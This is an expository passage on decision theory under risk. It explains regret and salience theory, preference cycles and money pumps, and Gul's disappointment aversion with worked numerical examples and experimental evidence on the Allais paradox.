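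Bruhin and colleagues then sorted the participants into types. They classified 38% as following prospect theory, in which people evaluate each gamble by itself but give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Another 34% fitted salience theory, a relative of regret theory in which people give extra weight to the states where the options' payoffs contrast most. The remaining 28% maximised expected utility. Like regret theory, salience theory predicts no Allais pattern with the kind of dependent payoffs used in the experiment. The 34% is therefore evidence that many people compare options state by state, but it doesn't measure how many do so because of regret.

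To check the estimated types, the researchers used them to predict a different set of answers, in which people chose between two gambles and later valued each one alone. The salience types' choices contradicted their valuations about 1.5 times as often as the other types' did, as the model predicted. The alternative also seemed to have more influence when one option was a sure sum, as A is in Allais's first pair.

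Regret theory also predicts attitudes to risk in simpler choices. Suppose that choiceless utility is proportional to money, and that a person chooses between a chance p of winning 1 and a sure payment of p. With the squared Q, the gamble scores p(1 − p)² and the sure payment scores (1 − p)p², so the person gambles when p is below one half and takes the sure payment when it is above. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, tested the predicted risk seeking at low probabilities and risk aversion at high ones. Most participants were averse to regret, but they did not show the predicted attitudes to risk.

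### Cycles of preference

The regret rule compares two options at a time, and nothing forces the comparisons to fit together into a single ranking. Consider three options over three equally likely states, with their choiceless utilities:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

X is behind Y by 1 in the first two states and ahead by 2 in the third. With the squared Q, the sum is (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, so X beats Y. In the same way, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

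All three options offer an equal chance of 0, 1 and 2, so a ranking based on probabilities would have to rank them equally. The person would still prefer X to Y if Y paid slightly more in every state, and would then be choosing a stochastically dominated gamble. But they would never choose an option that paid less than the alternative in every state, because every term in the sum would count against it.

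These cycles have a close connection with the Allais paradox. Replace 0, 1 and 2 in the table with the choiceless utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Each of the three comparisons then gives one third of

Q(gap from nothing to $5 million) − Q(gap from nothing to $1 million) − Q(gap from $1 million to $5 million).

This is positive under exactly the condition that Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan found necessary for the Allais pattern. So anyone who shows the pattern because of this kind of regret must also have cyclical preferences over some gambles with the same three prizes.

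### Whether people have cyclical preferences

Cycles allow regret theory to explain the preference reversals that Machina's method cannot, in which people choose one bet but set a higher price on the other. Suppose that ten tickets settle two bets, and compare both with a sure sum:

| Option | Tickets 1–3 | Tickets 4–6 | Tickets 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely prize | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large prize | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
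| Sure sum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the squared Q, the likely prize beats the large prize by 0.300 to 0.192, the large prize beats the sure sum by 0.432 to 0.252, and the sure sum beats the likely prize by 0.144 to 0.096. Someone with these preferences shows the usual preference reversal. They choose the likely prize over the large one, but would demand more than the sure sum to give up the large prize and accept less than the sure sum for the likely one.

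If this explanation is correct, people should also cycle when they make choices without setting prices. Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden tested this in experiments published in 1989 and 1991. According to a later paper by Humphrey, they found significant violations of transitivity in the direction that regret theory predicts. Starmer and Sugden later pointed out two other possible causes, event splitting and how the experiments framed the options, and reran the original tests to examine them.

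Even if the cycles are real, they may not extend to important decisions. In *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) propose a regret-based model that treats similar options differently from dissimilar ones. In that model, people can cycle among the similar gambles of a laboratory experiment and still make transitive choices about large investments or insurance. The experiments are consistent with this pattern, but the model does not establish that people behave this way.

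### When regret preferences are transitive

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) prove in *Transitive regret* that if people compare outcomes state by state, regret preferences that depart from expected utility must be intransitive. Regret of this kind therefore cannot explain the Allais pattern without producing cycles.

Their argument uses a disputed claim, that transitive and continuous regret preferences must treat any two options with the same probabilities as equally good. Chang and Liu (2024) give counterexamples to it in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*. But the conclusion holds without this claim for the rule that adds up p × Q, because the three-state table produces a cycle unless Q of a whole gap always equals the sum of Q for its two parts. The only increasing functions with this property are straight lines, which give expected utility.

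The answer changes if people only ever compare gambles with separate draws. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that the rule is then transitive for one family of functions, in which Q is proportional to exp(kz) − exp(−kz) for some positive k. Each gamble then has a score of its own, which is the average of exp(k × utility) divided by the average of exp(−k × utility). With the earlier utilities and k = 3, the scores are:

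| Gamble | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 403 |
| B | 391 |
| C | 3.5 |
| D | 5.7 |

This person has the Allais pattern but cannot cycle among independent gambles, because the score is a smooth function of the probabilities. This also makes the theory a special case of Machina's method. It satisfies betweenness too, because mixing two gambles averages both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, similarly find that transitive regret need not reduce to expected utility, and is consistent with betweenness, when people compare each outcome with the whole rejected gamble.

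Drawing each option's payoff separately does not by itself prevent cyclic preferences. Koch and colleagues describe three options, each with three equally likely payoffs. The first pays 2, 4 or 9; the second pays 1, 6 or 8; and the third pays 3, 5 or 7. A person who cares only about which option is likelier to pay more will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, because in each pair the preferred option pays more with probability 5/9.

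### The money pump and the defence of regret

The standard objection to cyclical preferences is that a dealer can exploit them. Suppose that someone with the preferences in the three-state table owns Z. They prefer Y to Z, X to Y and Z to X, so they pay a small fee to exchange Z for Y, another to exchange Y for X, and a third to exchange X for Z. They own Z again but have paid three fees. This money pump is simpler than the sure-loss argument against Machina because no risk is run between the trades, so Machina's reply that risks already run still matter does not answer it.

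In their 1982 paper, Loomes and Sugden defended regret preferences as rational. They argued that a feeling such as regret is an experience, neither rational nor irrational, and that people who expect to feel it are entitled to take it into account. They also denied that cyclic preferences are contradictory. Choosing X and rejecting Y feels different from choosing X and rejecting Z, so a preference in one pair need not carry over to another.

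This defence implies that preferences can change when more options become available. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) allows for this. For choices between two options, its axioms resemble those from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility, but without transitivity. With more options, the preference between any two depends on what else the person could choose. X, Y and Z are rearrangements of one another, so when all three are available, a person who weighs all the forgone outcomes alike has no reason to prefer one or to pay to exchange one for another.

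The reply works for someone who can see the whole series of trades in advance. A dealer who reveals the offers one at a time can still collect the fees from a person who compares each offer only with what they own. To avoid this, that person would have to remember the options they gave up or notice that the trades were leading back to where they started.

Koch and colleagues provide a more general foundation that includes regret theory as a special case. They study counterfactual utility, which depends on what each available decision would have produced as well as on what actually happened. A doctor might use it to treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. Koch and colleagues apply the usual axioms of expected utility, including transitivity and independence, to descriptions that specify the decision and the outcomes of all the options. Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly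 when a person maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility.

On this account, the common ratio effect does not violate independence. Scaling down the chances of winning also changes the possible outcomes of the rejected option, so the second pair is not the first pair mixed with the same third gamble. With separate draws and a large enough λ, Bell's formula reproduces the majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's problem. Similarly, the cycle disappears because "X when Y was the alternative" and "X when Z was the alternative" are different items in the ranking.

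These axioms make regret preferences coherent, but the dealer can still exploit a person who satisfies them, because that person still prefers Y to Z, X to Y and Z to X when each pair comes up alone, and pays for each exchange. Koch and colleagues also describe a way of choosing that rules out cycles, in which people judge every option against a fixed list of alternatives, including any that are currently unavailable. But a preference between two options can then depend on a third that the person cannot have.

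## Disappointment theory

Regret depends on what another option would have paid, whereas disappointment depends on what the person expected from the gamble they have. Someone who receives B as a gift and wins nothing has no choice to regret, but will still be disappointed because they had a 99% chance of becoming a millionaire. A person who dislikes disappointment has a reason to prefer A to B, because A cannot disappoint. They have little such reason to prefer C to D, because those two are almost equally likely to disappoint. In this theory the value of each gamble again doesn't depend on the alternatives, so preferences are transitive and don't change when prizes are rearranged across lottery tickets.

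### What counts as disappointing

The same sum can be worth different amounts. Winning $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery may leave someone happier than receiving $10,000 as the lowest prize. Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, measures disappointment from a prior expectation and suggests that people pay a premium to avoid it. For a chance p of winning x and otherwise nothing, the expected payoff is px. A winner ends up (1 − p)x above it and a loser px below it. If disappointment outweighs elation by k for each dollar of these gaps, the gamble is worth

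px − k × p(1 − p)x.

With k = 0.5, this formula reproduces the majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,880, less than the sure 3,000. A 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 480, more than the 469 for a 25% chance of 3,000. The formula deducts 320 for the larger prize in both pairs, but makes a deduction for the smaller prize only when that prize is uncertain. If k is above 1, however, the formula makes a small chance of a prize worse than no chance.

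In Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, the reference point is the gamble's expected utility, m. Its value is

the sum over all outcomes of p × [u + H(u − m)],

where H is positive for elation and negative for disappointment. Equal amounts of elation and disappointment cancel out, but large gaps count more than proportionally. Suppose that the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 0.87 and 1, and that H squares each gap and keeps its sign. A then scores 0.870, B 0.868, C 0.153 and D 0.172, which gives the Allais pattern. B carries a small risk of a huge disappointment, whereas D offers a small chance of a huge elation.

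In *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (1991), Gul's reference point is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. An outcome disappoints if it is worse than that sum.

### Gul's formula

Gul's theory adds one number, β, to expected utility. The value V of a gamble is

V = expected utility − β × expected shortfall of utility below V.

The shortfall is V − u for each outcome with a utility below V, and zero for the others. The parameter β must be above −1. If β is 0, V is the expected utility. The person is averse to disappointment if β is positive and seeks elation if it is negative.

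V appears on both sides of the equation because a gamble's value depends on which outcomes disappoint, which depends on its value. The equation can be solved by guessing which outcomes disappoint, calculating V and checking the guess. With β = 1 and the utilities above, gamble B has an expected utility of 0.89 × 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.8743. If only winning nothing disappoints, then V = 0.8743 − 0.01 × V, so V = 0.8743/1.01 = 0.866. This is below 0.87, so $1 million does not disappoint and the guess is right. Guessing that $1 million also disappoints gives V = 0.868, which is still below 0.87 and so contradicts the guess. For any gamble, only one value of V passes the check.

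| Gamble | Expected utility | Chance of disappointment | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.870 | 0 | 0.870 |
| B | 0.874 | 1% | 0.866 |
| C | 0.0957 | 89% | 0.0506 |
| D | 0.100 | 90% | 0.0526 |

Without disappointment this person would choose B and D. Aversion to it reverses the first choice and leaves the second alone.

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) makes the reason clearer. In its description of the calculation, the person behaves as if the odds of a disappointing result were 1 + β times their true size. With β = 1, the odds of winning nothing double, which lowers the value of B but cannot affect A. The doubling also roughly halves the values of C and D, so their order stays the same.

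A range of utilities produces the Allais pattern. With β = 1, the person prefers A to B if u($1 million) is above 0.10/0.12 = 0.833, and D to C if it is below (0.10 × 1.89)/(0.11 × 1.90) = 0.904. Anyone between these limits shows the pattern. When β is 0, both limits equal 10/11, so the pattern cannot occur. When β is negative, the first limit is higher than the second, so only the reverse pattern is possible. Gul therefore identifies Allais behaviour with a positive β.

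The theory rests on a weaker version of the independence axiom, which *Generalized Disappointment Aversion and Asset Prices* (Routledge and Zin, 2003) sets out. Suppose a person prefers one gamble to another, and both are mixed with the same sure outcome in the same proportion. The axiom requires the preference to hold if the two original gambles had the same total chance of disappointment and the mixing does not change which of their outcomes disappoint. A cannot disappoint and B can, so preferring A to B does not commit a person to preferring C to D. Gul's other main axiom, symmetry, ensures that the same utility function applies to outcomes above and below the reference point.

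### Why the curves fan out and then in

Gul's equation also determines the indifference curves in the probability triangle. Let p be the chance of nothing, q the chance of $5 million and v the utility of $1 million. For gambles worth less than a sure $1 million, V is below v and only winning nothing disappoints, so

V = q + v(1 − p − q) − βpV.

Holding V constant and rearranging gives a straight line with slope (v + βV)/(1 − v). The slope rises with V, so the curves fan out.

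When a gamble is worth more than a sure $1 million, winning only $1 million is disappointing too. This adds another deduction, β(1 − p − q)(V − v), to the equation, and the slope becomes (1 + β)v/(1 − v + β(V − v)). V is now in the denominator, so the slope falls as V rises, and the curves fan in.

With β = 1 and v = 0.87, the slope of the indifference curves rises from 6.7 for the worst gambles to 13.4 on the curve through the sure $1 million, then falls back to 6.7 for the best. The lines AB and CD have a slope of 10, so the curves are steeper than these lines near A, where the person is more cautious, and flatter near C, where the person is less cautious.

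The fanning in leads to a prediction that Allais's questions do not test. If the 89% chance of $1 million that A and B share is replaced with an 89% chance of $5 million, the safer gamble offers $5 million with probability 89% and $1 million otherwise. The riskier one offers $5 million with probability 99% and nothing otherwise. V is 0.974 for the safer gamble and 0.980 for the riskier one, so the person who chose A chooses the riskier one here. Under Machina's Hypothesis II, anyone who prefers A to B must choose the safer gamble. Gul's prediction agrees with the mixed fan found in the experiments on rats and people.

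Gul's theory is not a special case of Machina's method, although both give each gamble a value that depends only on its probabilities. In *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020) point out that Gul's V is not smooth enough for the local utility approach. V has a kink wherever a gamble is exactly as good as one of its own outcomes, as A is.

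### Betweenness and its tests

The curves are straight because, for a fixed V, Gul's equation is linear in the probabilities. The theory therefore satisfies betweenness, which implies that a mixture of two equally good gambles is as good as either one. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, showed that betweenness, together with standard assumptions, leads to a formula with V on both sides, such as Gul's.

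Dekel also finds betweenness appealing as a norm. Someone who likes mixtures might toss a coin to decide between two equally good gambles and then want to toss it again. Betweenness rules this out, but it does not protect a person from the dealer in the sure-loss argument. In the example above, the person would pay to exchange C for D. If the coin then landed heads, they would value the remaining 10/11 chance of $5 million at 0.833 and pay again to exchange it for $1 million, which they value at 0.87.

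Evidence on betweenness is mixed. The rats, Prelec's students and the participants in McGranaghan's 2026 study all violated it. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul's Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, review earlier tests, including one from 1994 in which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho found systematic violations. But when Camerer and Ho allowed for random error, Gul's theory fitted their data about as well as prospect theory did. Pavlo Blavatskyy argued in 2006 that random errors could explain most of the violations known at the time, but he did not have the 2026 data.

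Other tests concern predictions specific to Gul's theory. For small stakes, a person with β = 1 should reject an even chance of winning or losing unless the gain is about twice the loss, and this ratio should not shrink as the stakes do. Under expected utility with a smooth utility function, by contrast, people become almost indifferent to risk when stakes are very small. In 1994, Graham Loomes and Uzi Segal looked for the pattern Gul predicts and found no support for it.

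Polisson, Quah and Renou (2015), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, reanalysed an experiment in which each person divided a budget between two assets 50 times. Each asset paid out in only one of two possible states. Allowing for mistakes that wasted up to a tenth of the budget, 81% of people chose as if maximising some utility function. Gul's theory could account for the choices of 54%, and expected utility for those of 52%. β therefore explained very little beyond expected utility, although gambles with only two outcomes do not test the theory's account of the Allais paradox.

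### Measuring β

If Gul is right, a person's β should be the same in every gamble. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt tested this with data from 40 French students, who answered questions about money, and 51 Spanish students, who answered questions about years of life.

The method begins by measuring utility without assuming a value for β. The French students considered a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 1,000 francs and a one-third chance of 500. Through a series of choices, they revealed how large the first prize had to be to make up for cutting the second to zero. They then repeated the procedure, starting each time from the new, larger prize. Each increase compensates for the same loss at the same probabilities, so the increases are equal in utility.

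Once the utilities are known, a single question is enough to measure β: what chance of the better of two prizes makes a gamble between them as good as a sure sum whose utility is halfway between theirs? Under expected utility, the answer is one half. An answer of two thirds means that β is 1.

The results contradicted a constant β. For monetary gains, 37.5% of students had a positive β when the sure sum was one sixth of the way up the utility scale, where a small chance of the better prize was enough to match it. At five sixths, 97.5% did. The share rose from 5% to 72.5% for losses and from 4% to 91% for years of life. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt suggest that people do not count on an unlikely success and so feel little disappointment when it does not happen. Of the disappointment theories they considered, only Loomes and Sugden's from 1986 predicts this increase, though Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt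 did not design their method to measure that theory.

This finding complicates the theory more than it weakens its explanation of the Allais pattern. For example, if β is 3 for B, where success is nearly certain, and −0.5 for C and D, where it is unlikely, the pattern holds whenever u($1 million) is between 0.714 and 0.917. This range is wider than when β is 1 throughout.

The reverse Allais pattern is a more serious difficulty. With a positive β, indifference curves are steepest on the line through the sure middle prize. In any common consequence problem that begins with that sure prize, replacing the shared outcome can therefore make a person less cautious but not more cautious. A negative β allows only the opposite change. Many experiments have found Allais's pattern at Allais's probabilities and the reverse pattern when the probability is split evenly, and no single β can produce both.

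Blavatskyy has proposed a revision that can produce both. Like Loomes and Sugden's theory, it measures disappointment from the gamble's expected utility, but it adds a second parameter to represent a taste for gambling. It also allows violations of betweenness. The revision accommodates more of the evidence than Gul's theory, but it rules out fewer patterns of choice.

### Gambles in several stages

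Under disappointment theory, people may care how they learn the result of a gamble. In *Dynamic Disappointment Aversion*, Artstein-Avidan and Dillenberger extend Gul's theory to gambles that unfold over time and prove that splitting a gamble into stages lowers its value for anyone averse to disappointment.

If someone has a one-quarter chance of winning a prize with a utility of 1, and β = 1, a single draw is worth 0.25/1.75 = 0.143 to them. Suppose instead that they must win two coin tosses, and that they value each stage by replacing what follows with its certainty equivalent. After winning the first toss, they have an even chance of the prize, worth 0.5/1.5 = 0.333. Before the first toss, they have an even chance of reaching that position, worth 0.333/3 = 0.111. The two-stage gamble is worth less, even though the probability of winning is the same, because they could be disappointed at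 either of two stages, the second after their hopes have risen.

Experiments on investment give similar evidence. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters found in 1997 that people put less money into risky assets when they evaluated the results more often, and a later experiment found an even stronger effect among professional traders. Aversion to losses relative to current wealth could also explain this behaviour.

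The Allais pattern also disappears when the gambles are split into stages. Suppose the four gambles begin with the lopsided coin and the person values them stage by stage. The value of B falls to 0.863 and that of D to 0.0485, while A and C keep their values, so the person chooses A and C. This may partly explain why the pattern was so much rarer when John Conlisk presented the gambles in steps. It does not explain why the reverse pattern became more common, because someone who values gambles this way cannot show either pattern.

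### Is disappointment part of the outcome?

On another reading of Gul's formula, people with the Allais pattern do maximise expected utility. This reading deducts disappointment from the utility of each disappointing outcome rather than from the value of the whole gamble. In the example, winning nothing has a utility of −0.866 in B but only −0.053 in D. V is then the expected utility of these redescribed outcomes.

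On this reading, losing an almost certain fortune and losing a long shot are different outcomes, even though both pay nothing. The coin argument for independence depends on the options after heads staying the same when the tails prize changes. But changing that prize from $1 million to nothing makes an unlucky result after heads less disappointing. The second pair of gambles therefore differs from the first in more than the shared outcome, so choosing A and D does not violate independence. Koch and colleagues apply the same argument to regret.

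Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt report that Loomes and Sugden saw nothing irrational in maximising expected satisfaction and counting disappointment and elation as part of it. Bell likewise offered a theory of disappointment as advice on how to choose. If people feel worse after losing B than after losing D, it would be odd for rational choice to require them to ignore the difference.

The usual reply is that redescribing the outcomes can make any choices consistent with independence. Someone who chooses B and C, for example, could also claim that winning nothing feels different in the two pairs. If a theorist may distinguish outcomes whenever a violation appears, the axiom does not restrict which gambles people will or should choose, and the claim that Allais choosers satisfy it is trivial.

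The standard derivation of utilities also poses a problem, because it relies on preferences among all gambles over the outcomes, including each outcome for certain. Nobody can receive "nothing, after almost winning a fortune" for certain, because a person who is certain to receive nothing has no chance of winning a fortune. The standard method therefore cannot establish the utility of that outcome.

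Defenders of redescription can answer the charge of emptiness by limiting which distinctions count. They might require evidence of disappointment that is separate from the disputed choices. Gul's formula sets a different limit, because the utilities and β determine the disappointment in every gamble, which is why Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt could find evidence against it. But the testable content then comes from the theory of disappointment, and calling the result expected utility adds no further prediction about choices between sums of money.

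The defence also depends on people anticipating disappointment, and choices that fit Gul's formula do not show that they do. Bellini and colleagues describe someone who learns the value of a gamble from repeated experience, adjusting their estimate after each result but giving bad surprises 1 + β times as much weight as good ones. The estimate converges on Gul's V. Such a person could show the Allais pattern without expecting to feel anything, and there would be no disappointment to include when redescribing their outcomes.
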